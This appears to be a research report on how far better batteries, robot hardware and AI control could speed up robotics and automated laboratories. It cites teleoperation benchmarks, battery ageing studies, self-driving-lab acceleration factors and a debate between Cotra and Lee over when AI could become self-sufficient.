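If an Atlas robot swaps its batteries, doubling their energy density would add less than 1% to its working day, or slightly over 1% with heavy lifting. Swapping requires spare batteries and somewhere to charge them.

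A robot that runs on a power cable isn't limited by a battery, but the cable restricts where it can go and can catch on things, so it suits a robot that serves one machine. Fixed arms and rail-powered carriages don't need batteries either, and they make up much of the equipment in factories and automated laboratories. Better batteries would therefore speed up indoor work only slightly. They would help far more on farms, building sites and other places where robots work a long way from a charger.

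Robots need long-lasting batteries if they recharge often. Running around the clock, Digit 5 would charge more than 14 times a day, or over 5,000 times a year. Figure 03 would charge nearly four times a day, so a battery good for 1,000 full charges would wear out in under nine months. Partial charges cause less wear, which is one advantage of keeping some charge in reserve. Agility and its battery supplier, Nyobolt, didn't publish a lifetime for the Digit 5 battery.

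### Cheaper much faster than lighter

The price of lithium-ion cells, adjusted for inflation, fell by 99% between 1991 and 2024, according to Our World in Data's *The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 99% since 1991* (2026). The energy density of the best commercial cells rose a little more than threefold, from about 80 Wh per kilogram in 1991 to 250 in 2018. The latest cells for electric cars reach 265 Wh per kilogram, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

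These figures amount to a price fall of 13% a year and a density gain of about 3.5% a year. At that pace, the 20% improvement in the Figure 03 example would take five years, and the doubling would take 20 years. Some specialised cells are well ahead of the trend. The American company Amprius sells drone cells that store up to 450 Wh per kilogram, but such cells cost more and usually survive fewer charges.

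The average price of complete battery packs fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, with an 8% drop in the last year, according to *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* by McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. BloombergNEF forecast a further fall to $105 in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). That forecast could be too low, because lithium cost more than twice as much at the beginning of 2026 as a year earlier.

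At $108 per kWh, a 2.3 kWh battery costs about $250. Robot makers pay more because they buy custom packs in small numbers, but even several times that amount is a small part of the price of a humanoid. Another 90% fall in battery prices would hardly make robots cheaper.

It is hard to tell how much of the past fall in cell prices came from research. Between 1992 and 2016, prices dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the number of cells ever made, a pattern called an experience curve. Prices also dropped by about 40% with each doubling of the number of battery patents, and both curves fit the data well. Because production and research grew together, past prices can't show what would happen if AI greatly increased research while factories grew at their usual pace.

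### How much further density can rise

When a lithium-ion cell discharges, lithium moves from the negative electrode to the positive one, while electrons take the outside route through the robot's circuits. The most energy that a kilogram of electrode material can deliver is

V ÷ (1/C₊ + 1/C₋)

where V is the cell's voltage and C₊ and C₋ are the amounts of charge, in ampere-hours, that a kilogram of the positive and negative material can store.

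In many electric cars the positive electrode is NMC, an oxide of lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt. A good version stores about 200 ampere-hours per kilogram in normal use. The negative electrode is usually graphite, which stores 372. At 3.7 volts, the formula gives about 480 Wh per kilogram of electrode material. Real cells store only 265 Wh per kilogram because they also contain metal foils, liquid electrolyte and a case, none of which stores energy. The table compares NMC cells with lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheaper, and with two designs that replace graphite with lithium metal.

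| Positive electrode | Negative electrode | Limit, electrode materials only (Wh/kg) | Latest car cells (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFP | Graphite | 385 | 205 |
| NMC | Graphite | 480 | 265 |
| NMC | Lithium metal | 720 | not in mass production |
| Sulphur | Lithium metal | 2,500 | not in mass production |

Doubling the energy density of today's best car cells would mean reaching 530 Wh per kilogram. An NMC and graphite cell couldn't reach that even if it contained nothing but electrode material, so doubling requires a different chemistry. A cell with lithium metal instead of graphite, and the same proportion of foil, liquid and casing as today, would store about 400 Wh per kilogram, roughly 50% more than now. Silicon also stores far more lithium than graphite and can provide part of this gain, but it swells as it fills and tends to crack.

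Lithium metal is difficult to use because it reacts with the electrolyte and can grow needles that short-circuit the cell. Sulphur also forms some compounds that dissolve in the electrolyte, and practical sulphur cells have stayed far below their theoretical limit. Sodium-ion cells avoid lithium and work well in the cold, but the IEA puts the latest ones at only 175 Wh per kilogram.

A solid electrolyte might make lithium metal safe to use. The IEA says that cells with an entirely solid, rigid electrolyte are still prototypes, that the promised advantages have yet to appear in real use, and that solid-state batteries will probably remain a premium product until the early 2030s. It names humanoid robots as a possible early market. *The 8-Hour challenge* (Amir, 2026) reports that, according to the Korean manufacturer SK On, such batteries would have to justify a fourfold rise in manufacturing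 cost. That would raise the cost of a robot's battery from $250 to $1,000. A robot maker could accept a fourfold rise more easily than a car maker, whose batteries are about 30 times bigger.

### Finding, making and building

Before a new battery material can be used, someone has to find it, make it, build it into cells, test how the cells age, and work out how to manufacture it in quantity. AI has most clearly shortened the first step, finding the material. The cloud-computing project described earlier took days to finish a search that would have been impossible by hand.

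Computed properties are a poor guide to how long a battery lasts, though, so some groups train algorithms directly on data from working cells. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes how Ma, Kumar and colleagues did this for electrolyte solvents. Their model predicted each candidate's performance, estimated the uncertainty of that prediction, and used both to choose about ten electrolytes. The researchers made and tested these, added the results to the model's data and repeated the process. After seven rounds, or about 70 electrolytes, they had four new solvents that rivalled the best existing ones. That is impressively few tests, but the solvents only matched the state of the art, so the result is mainly evidence of a faster search rather than a better battery.

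*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reports a similar search through 720 recipes for lithium-metal cells. After three rounds, the average lifetime of the cells tested had roughly tripled. These were symmetric cells, with lithium metal on both sides, which help test whether an electrolyte can survive contact with lithium. But the spare lithium can hide losses that would soon ruin a commercial cell. The rising average also shows only that the algorithm was choosing better recipes than before, and some of the original recipes may have been very poor.

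How much AI helps with making a material depends on the material. A robot can mix a liquid electrolyte in minutes, whereas the solid electrolytes in the Berkeley group's laboratory each needed 21 hours of heating. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that Berkeley's A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that the lab had to correct a well-known 2023 paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials it reported were new.

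People still do much of the practical work in other battery research. In *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries* (2026), language models guided by experts helped with the search, and one researcher conducted the experiments. In *Machine Learning-Guided Screening of Advantageous Solvents for Solid Polymer Electrolytes* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one person built the models, made the materials and ran the electrochemical tests.

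Building realistic cells has changed less. Researchers usually begin with coin-sized cells and later move to pouch cells, flat foil packets much closer to the cells in products. The search for fluorinated additives got as far as pouch cells, as did another project in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, in which a robot mixed electrolytes while an algorithm searched for the most conductive recipe. In both cases AI helped decide what went into the cell, but someone still had to coat the electrodes, fill the cell and seal it.

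### Ageing tests

A cell can work well for months and then fail quickly, so researchers traditionally measure its lifetime by charging and discharging it until it wears out. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) found a way to predict the lifetime early. They ran 124 commercial LFP cells under various fast-charging schedules until each had lost a fifth of its rated capacity, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles of charging and discharging.

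After 100 cycles most cells had lost almost no capacity, so capacity alone was little help in predicting their lifetimes. Voltage was more useful because it falls along a curve as a cell discharges, and damage inside the cell changes the shape of that curve before reducing capacity. The researchers measured how unevenly each cell's curve had shifted between cycle 10 and cycle 100. Their best model predicted the lifetimes of cells not used to train it with an average error of 9.1%.

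A year later, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* to search 224 ways of charging a cell to 80% in ten minutes for those that would wear it out least. They tested a batch of cells for 100 cycles, which took about four days, predicted the cells' lifetimes and used an algorithm to choose the charging schedules for the next batch. They found good schedules in 16 days, whereas testing every schedule until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500. The improvement needed no new material, and a company can send a better charging schedule to robots already in use.

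Both experiments used one type of cell, so the model had data on how that type fails. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) addresses new designs, which are harder to predict. Its model learned from public records of small cylindrical cells and then predicted the average lifetimes of large pouch cells, with an error of 7.2% across 123 cells of eight designs. The paper estimates that this takes 98% less time than normal industrial testing. Farasis Energy, a battery maker, funded the study and supplied the cells and data. If the result holds for other manufacturers, ageing tests would no longer be the slowest part of improving a familiar kind of battery. A lithium-metal cell with an unfamiliar electrolyte might still fail in a way that does not appear in earlier records.

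The older way to speed up a battery test is to make conditions harsher, usually with heat, but this can make the worse cell look better. Suppose that at 25 °C, cell A loses 2% of its capacity a year through a reaction that doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, while cell B loses 1% a year through a different reaction that triples in speed. At 45 °C, A loses 8% a year and B loses 9%, so A looks better in the hot test even though B would last twice as long at 25 °C. A test in a warm chamber would also miss the lithium that may build up as metal on the graphite, instead of moving into it, when a battery charges quickly in the cold.

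Rapid cycling misses most of the slow ageing that happens at rest, as does running a reducer day and night. Tests can also underestimate battery life. In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2024) discharged some cells at the steady current common in laboratories and others with the stops and starts of real driving. At the same average current, the realistic pattern made cells last up to 38% longer.

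Robots in heavy use would ease part of this problem. A car that charges fully twice a week takes nearly ten years to reach 1,000 cycles, but Digit 5 could get there in ten weeks. A company with a few hundred robots would soon learn how its batteries wear out from use, without accelerated tests, but it would still have to wait to learn how they age over a decade.

### From the laboratory to the factory

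AI-discovered materials are hard to find in batteries available in large numbers. SES AI, whose head expects such materials to improve robot batteries, comes closest. In January 2025 it presented a cylindrical cell for humanoid robots that it calls "AI-enhanced" and credits to its AI work on electrolytes. Without a comparison against the same cell with an ordinary electrolyte, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed. The academic searches described above ended with laboratory cells.

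AI has shortened manufacturing less than any other step. The IEA says most battery factories can take more than five years after opening to get close to their planned output. New producers throw away much of what they make at first, but a factory is competitive only if more than 90% of its cells are good enough to sell. Even experienced companies are slower in places with few skilled workers and equipment suppliers. New chemistries take even longer. Toyota tested a prototype with a solid-state battery in 2021 and plans to sell its first car with an all-solid-state battery by 2028.

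An electrolyte additive could reach production much faster than a solid electrolyte, because factories can often add it to the liquid electrolyte they already use. A solid electrolyte may need new machines and high pressure to keep its layers in contact. AI could help by finding materials that suit existing production lines and by spotting faults early enough to cut waste. Robots need so few batteries compared with cars that one modest factory could supply many robots. At 2.3 kWh each, a million humanoids would need 2.3 GWh, about 0.2% of the battery capacity that went into electric vehicles in 2025.

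## Whether robots are held back by their bodies or their control

Better motors, sensors and batteries speed up robots only where the existing parts slow them down. A robot that keeps dropping glass vials needs a new hand if its fingers can't press gently enough, but it needs a better AI model if the hand is good enough and the software closes it at the wrong moment.

Advances in AI speed up progress in robotics directly if robots are limited by their control, and research on components then adds little. If they are limited by their bodies, further progress requires new hardware, however capable the AI becomes.

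### The remote-operation test

The best way to tell whether a robot is held back by its body or its control is to have a skilled person control it instead of software. The operator watches the robot, often through its cameras, and moves a set of controls whose motion the robot copies. If a person can do a job this way, the robot's body is good enough for it, and an AI model that fails at the same job on the same robot has a control problem.

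When a person operating the robot remotely fails at a task, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the controls may be clumsy or may not let the operator feel what the robot is touching. The test therefore gives a minimum for what the body can do. It can also overstate what the robot can do if the operator stands close enough to see things that its cameras miss. Most trials last only minutes, so they don't measure wear.

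*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared people working by hand, people operating a robot remotely and AI models controlling the robot. The task was to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the robot was an arm with a two-finger gripper. According to the launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, people moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 by operating the robot. The best of four AI models moved 64, and it ran out of time with about half the items still to move. People were about four times as fast by hand as by remote operation, a gap that comes from the robot's body and the remote controls together. Remote operation was about five times as fast as the best model, and better software could close this second gap without new hardware. On a measure that also penalises failures, Arkhangelskiy puts the second gap at about seven times.

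The gap in success rates can be even wider. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 tasks, including inserting tubes and plugging in a charger, on three kinds of robot. Expert operators, each with over 1,500 hours of practice, succeeded every time, while the best of ten AI models succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts. No model plugged in the charger, and none inserted the tubes more than once in ten tries.

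Other studies compared remote operation only with bare hands. In *TeleDex* (2026), seven people controlled a robot hand with a smartphone after two minutes of practice. All of them completed every task, but they took about three times as long as a person using bare hands at demonstration pace. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people also took three times as long to complete a fine eye-surgery task remotely as by hand. They used 58 separate movements remotely, compared with about 17 by hand. The time gap was still shrinking with practice.

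*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of controlling a robot remotely on ten household tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice, with 40 attempts at each task per method. With virtual-reality controls, people succeeded 77% of the time and took nearly 11 times as long as with their bare hands. With controls that push back when software predicts that a movement will end in failure, success on the same robot rose to 98.5%, and the tasks took about six times as long as by hand.

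| Study | Measure | Bare hands | Remote operation | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing PhAIL* | Items moved per hour | 1,331 | 330 | 64 |
| Chen and colleagues | Success on 18 tasks | not measured | 100% | 12.8% |
| *TeleDex* | Time to move three objects across and back | 23 s | 74 s | not tested |
| *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* | Time for an eye-surgery task | 37 s | 111 s | not tested |
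| Zhou and colleagues | Total time for ten tasks, best controls | 137 s | 844 s | not tested |

Some of robots' slowness comes from the controls people use to operate them. In *DEX-Mouse* (2026), a controller with under $150 of parts let people work faster and more successfully than a commercial glove costing about $7,000. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), giving the operator touch feedback raised success on all six tasks by 2 to 16 percentage points, although four of the tasks took longer.

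The body matters too, and some jobs need a better hand no matter how good the control is. *Belt-Finger* (2026) describes a gripper with soft moving belts on its fingers, which can turn an object without moving the arm. In a ten-task comparison, it succeeded at everything, while ordinary parallel fingers failed half the time.

### What AI models could do by late 2026

The models in these comparisons are mostly vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn largely from recordings of people operating robots, and small changes can make them perform worse. In the bin-picking test, moving a camera so that one bin hid the other cut one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Another model with the same cameras handled the change much better, so the software was at least partly responsible for the drop.

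Those results date from the first half of 2026. By November, general language models had overtaken the specialised ones. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, run by the robotics company XDOF with 30 attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The robots had no touch sensors, yet success doubled in two months on the same benchmark, so their bodies can't have been the main limit.

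Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a specialised model that folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training included no laundry folding on those arms. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who had an average of 375 hours of remote-operation experience and were also trying the task on that robot for the first time. The company doesn't claim that the model matched the operators' speed.

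Speed is now the most obvious weakness of the general models. GPT-6.2 Astra needs about ten seconds to work out each new batch of movements, during which the arm can't adjust its grip. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the top model would finish nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend covers less than three months and depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

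Specialised models are much cheaper to run than general ones. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes one, available from $3 an hour, that can control two-armed robots it wasn't trained on. General models also still need help with more complicated bodies. Anthropic tested models up to Claude Mythos Preview, and none could control a humanoid without a separate, pretrained controller for its movements. A likely arrangement is for a slow general model to plan the work and a fast specialised one to carry it out.

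### Binder's case that hardware is good enough

Binder argues that once AI can do every remote job, it will also be able to do physical work. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so an AI that could do them all would only need machines to control. Binder thinks existing machines are good enough, citing industrial arms, remote manipulators, simple prostheses and the possibility of redesigning workplaces.

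Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. They did little general work because they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. This is good evidence that control, rather than hardware, held arms back. It doesn't show the same for hands, because an arm that can position a car door to within a fraction of a millimetre may still have a gripper that can't turn a screw.

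People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. These cases show that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled work. But Binder points out that remote control was only worthwhile where a person couldn't be present. This fits the measurements above, in which people could do nearly everything through a robot but took three to six times as long.

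Slowness alone may not matter much. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. A robot working at a quarter of the worker's speed, as in the bin-picking test, would take about 24 weeks, ignoring power, repairs and supervision. That would still be an excellent investment if the robot lasts well beyond 24 weeks.

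Binder's third piece of evidence is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, which people use to farm and weld. It has no sense of touch, so it bears directly on Brooks's claim that dexterity depends on touch. But the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and often has a natural hand to do the delicate part of the job. A robot with two hooks would have neither advantage, so the comparison overstates what it could do. Still, the prosthesis shows that a good controller can make up for a very crude hand, as the operators did in the robot tests.

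Binder also expects workplaces to change. Factories need dexterity today because people designed them for human hands, but a robot could have a screwdriver mounted on its arm instead of gripping one. *SwapBot* (2026) tested a similar idea with 12 people, who worked faster and succeeded more often when controlling a robot with interchangeable tools than when using a general remote-operation tool. Redesign works best in a new factory or laboratory, and it doesn't help a robot that has to repair an old boiler in someone's home.

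Binder's evidence leaves out durability. A remote manipulator shows that a machine can do a job, but not that a cheap one can do it 10,000 times a day for years. Today's leading robot hands would last only one or two months in busy warehouse work, according to the makers' ratings that Pei collected. Binder is probably right that hardware is good enough to start automating most indoor work, but the case is weaker that it can do that work cheaply without people nearby to repair it.

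### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Cotra and Lee discuss a more demanding milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. This means AI systems with enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median forecast of 50 years.

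Lee and Cotra disagree about robot hands. Lee thinks no humanoid on sale comes close to a person at handling objects. Cotra suspects poor control is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars, though she says the touch and dexterity of existing robots could also fall short. The results from remotely operated robots mostly support Cotra's view for work on a table or bench.

Lee's argument about reliability and repair is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and the company has grown a lot, but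 the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

Cotra asks whether extrapolating would be right once robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agrees that falling manufacturing costs are predictable at that stage, but doesn't think the same is true of repairs. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site. Cotra finds it plausible that a mostly automated economy could run AI systems with only thousands of people, but Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions.

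Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks and learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error takes time in a real factory, so this reply is more convincing for quick tasks than for ones that take weeks to show a result. Tacit knowledge is also a much smaller problem if people are still around to teach the AI, as they would be in most scenarios where robots speed up research.

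Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds. Cotra wants to know why robot hands aren't better, and whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. She would also track the quality of hands, the number of humanoids, and the share of chip and power production done by machines. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer. Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential.

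By late 2026, robot control was improving quickly and humanoid shipments were rising fast, which supports Cotra's view. But few of those robots were doing regular work, and there was little public evidence about repair costs.

### Reliability

A robot with a capable body and good control can still fail too often to work alone. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is pⁿ.

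| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps looks excellent in a short demonstration but would finish a 100-step job little more than a third of the time. A job ten times longer needs a failure rate per step about ten times lower to be finished as often. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

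Failures don't always ruin a job. If the robot notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time. Better control can therefore make up for an unreliable gripper when mistakes are reversible, such as dropping a spoon, but not when they are irreversible, such as spilling a sample.

Even the experts' perfect record on the 18 tasks is weak evidence of this kind of reliability. If they attempted each task ten times, as the AI models did, they succeeded 180 times in a row. That is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, or roughly one failure every 60 tasks.

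In the bin-picking test, the best model needed help about every four minutes. If helping took a minute each time, one person could keep at most five robots running, and together the robots would move about 256 items an hour. The same person could move 1,331 by hand, so at that failure rate, supervising the robots would waste the person's time even if the robots were free.

Results from paying customers are better, though the companies involved choose what to publish. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot ran on its own 92% of the time, and that another robot packed 165 products an hour in a warehouse with little human help. If people had to step in for the other 8%, the laundry robot would need about 38 minutes of attention in an eight-hour shift, and one person could look after at most 12 such robots. On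 Physical Intelligence's site, a partner that uses the company's models to package online orders says reliability rose considerably with each new model, which suggests that control caused many of the failures. None of these figures separates software mistakes from broken parts, so they are not enough to decide between better AI and better components.

### Four kinds of work

Laboratory handling depends mostly on control. Experts operating existing robots could insert tubes every time, while the best AI model succeeded once in ten attempts. Even novices operating robot hands in *DexTeleop-0* (2026) succeeded in 72% of their attempts at a task with tubes. Laboratories can also fix robot arms to a bench and choose containers that suit a simple gripper. Reliability matters more than speed. If a robot drops a powder sample that has spent 21 hours in a furnace, the laboratory loses nearly a day,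 but a robot working at a quarter of human speed would still be much faster than the furnace.

Control now limits robots in factory assembly, but their bodies could become the limit fairly soon. People could plug in the charger every time and no model could do it at all, so better software could greatly improve what existing robots can do. Developers are already working on this. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes training in simulation for aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts, and Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of practice data made robots faster at precise tasks. Once control is good enough, the speed of the arm and the lifetime of the hand will determine how much each robot produces. Touch may also matter more than it does in a laboratory. In *DexTeleop-0*, novices picked up a peg every time but inserted it in only 52%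 of attempts.

On construction sites, people already control excavators and cranes through levers, so these machines pass the remote-operation test, and better control could automate them without new bodies. But to fit pipes and cables in a half-finished building, a robot has to climb over rubble, reach into awkward spaces and carry its own battery. The tests above were all done at a table or bench, so they don't show that existing robots could do this work for a whole day, even with an expert at the controls. Robots' bodies probably limit this part of construction at least as much as their control does.

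Repair is the hardest of the four to automate. Faults vary, so a robot can't practise one task thousands of times as it can on an assembly line, and knowing how to fix an unusual fault is often tacit. More capable AI could help with both problems, but it can't make a robot fit into the crawl spaces or climb the telephone poles that Lee mentions, and a repairer can't redesign the surroundings before starting work. Manufacturers could build new machines from modules that a simple gripper can pull out and replace, but the machines already in use would still need something close to a human hand.

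## Automated laboratories and their measured speed-ups

Laboratory work is easier for robots than work on a building site. Researchers have let software choose the robots' experiments for about a decade, and some have measured how much faster they learn this way.

### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the highest yield, the share of the raw material that turns into product. One cycle has six steps:

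1. Software chooses a temperature.
2. A robot measures out the chemicals and mixes them.
3. A heater runs the reaction.
4. An instrument measures what came out.
5. Software converts the instrument's signal into a yield and checks for signs that something went wrong.
6. The software updates its model of how yield depends on temperature, and the cycle begins again.

Most of these laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. After each result, a statistical model predicts the yield at every untested temperature and estimates how wrong each prediction could be. The algorithm then selects temperatures where the predicted yield is high, the uncertainty is large, or both. In this invented example, the laboratory has measured yields of 40% at 100 °C and 60% at 140 °C.

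| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (percentage points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 51% | 4 | 55 |
| 145 °C | 61% | 2 | 63 |
| 160 °C | 62% | 9 | 71 |
| 200 °C | 45% | 20 | 65 |

A simple rule is to test the temperature with the highest sum, which is 160 °C. The predicted yield at 145 °C is almost the same, but 160 °C is more likely to turn out much better. An algorithm that counted uncertainty double would choose 200 °C, where the uncertainty is greatest. If the test at 160 °C gives a 70% yield, the model's predictions for nearby temperatures rise and their uncertainty falls, so the next test might be at 170 °C.

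Real searches usually vary several things at once, such as temperature, time and the amount of each ingredient. In the Berkeley and Tokyo experiments, a language model chose these values instead, so it could use general knowledge of chemistry as well as the results so far.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers compare a self-driving laboratory with a reference method, such as choosing experiments at random, in two ways:

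acceleration factor = n(reference) ÷ n(automated)

enhancement factor = y(automated) ÷ y(reference)

Here n is the number of experiments a method needs to reach a given result, and y is its best result after a given number of experiments. If random search takes 60 experiments to reach a 70% yield and the algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random search's best yield after 10 experiments is 56%, the enhancement factor at that point is 70 ÷ 56, or 1.25.

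Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that made such comparisons. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The usual reference was random search, which has an even chance of trying at least one of the best 1% of conditions within 69 experiments. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut 69 experiments to about 12.

The speed-up factor tended to rise with the number of variables. Trying ten values of one variable takes ten experiments, but trying every combination of ten values for each of four variables takes 10,000, so a good algorithm can skip many more experiments. The trend is loose, though, since two of the three highest factors came from searches with only four variables.

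Enhancement factors peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random search eventually finds good conditions too. The peaks varied greatly by problem: the highest was 23, in a search for catalysts, while two algorithms that searched for tough mechanical structures peaked at 1.2 and 1.1. No algorithm can achieve a large enhancement factor if the best possible result is only slightly better than a typical one.

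Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 26 come from simulated searches, which replay old data or query a computer model. These include the record of 100. The other seven come from physical experiments and have a median of 18, but some of these need careful reading. In a study of light-emitting nanocrystals, researchers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the possible conditions and used the results to train the algorithm. The algorithm then found a better result than any of these in four more experiments. The listed factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by four, but the laboratory ran 154 experiments in total, because the algorithm had learned from the first 150.

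Comparisons with people are rare. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. Another study compared an algorithm with 50 chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The median speed-up of 6 over random search therefore probably overstates the gain over an expert, especially in a short search.

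### What the factors leave out

The acceleration factor counts experiments, not days. For a whole project, the speed-up is

(S₁ + n₁t₁) ÷ (S₂ + n₂t₂)

where S is the time needed to set up, n the number of experiments and t the time each one takes. The subscript 1 stands for working by hand and 2 for the automated laboratory.

Suppose a project takes people 60 experiments at one a day, and they can start immediately. An automated laboratory needs only ten experiments, also at one a day, but takes 180 days to build. Its acceleration factor is 6, yet the project takes 190 days instead of 60. If the laboratory could then move to similar projects unchanged, it would finish the fourth project sooner than people who had done all four by hand. If engineers had to spend 30 days adapting it each time, every later project would take 40 days, which is only 1.5 times as fast as working by hand.

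The factor can also understate the benefit, because robots work at night and often complete more experiments a day than people. The hundredfold speed-up that Sisson reports for Berkeley's A-Lab is a gain in the rate of work rather than in the choice of experiments.

The cost of equipment is becoming less of an obstacle. Undergraduates at the University of Chicago built a system that grows thin silver films, and it cost less than $100,000, about a tenth of what earlier commercial efforts had cost. It reached its targets in an average of 2.3 attempts, according to the university's *Self-driving lab learns to grow materials on its own*. Silver is simple and well understood, so a new compound could take many more attempts.

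Failed experiments also distort the figures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue that laboratories should report four numbers: experiments attempted, valid measurements, candidate discoveries, and discoveries confirmed by fresh evidence. A laboratory could attempt 1,000 experiments, obtain 800 valid measurements, pick out ten promising materials and confirm two. Doubling its attempts would look like a twofold speed-up even if it still confirmed only two materials.

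Xu and colleagues also distinguish what the software commanded from what happened and what the instrument measured. Suppose the software commands 10 mg of a powder, a partly blocked dispenser delivers 6 mg, and the sample performs badly. If nothing weighs the powder, the algorithm will rate 10 mg as a poor choice and avoid it. A valid negative result and a failed experiment can produce the same reading, but they should lead to different decisions. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) points out that in biology, contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift can also go unnoticed.

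### Levels of autonomy

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* compares laboratories with cars, which engineers rate from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). The company, which runs automated biology laboratories, stresses that research needs flexibility more than throughput because the samples, instruments and procedures can change every day.

A single scale of automation works less well for laboratories than for cars. Xu and colleagues instead ask who makes or carries out each of six decisions: how to bring the sample and instrument together, how to prepare the sample, which experiment to choose, how to measure the result, how to interpret it, and how to confirm it. In the Berkeley battery laboratory, GPT-5 chose most of the compositions, but a person sealed every sample for the X-ray instrument. A factory-style laboratory might use robots to handle every sample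 and leave all the choices to a scientist. Neither laboratory is simply more automated than the other, and each would benefit from different hardware.

### The A-Lab dispute

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, the A-Lab team reported that robots had made dozens of new materials in days, without human help. The team later had to correct the paper. According to Sisson, critics doubted whether the data supported these claims and whether the materials were new.

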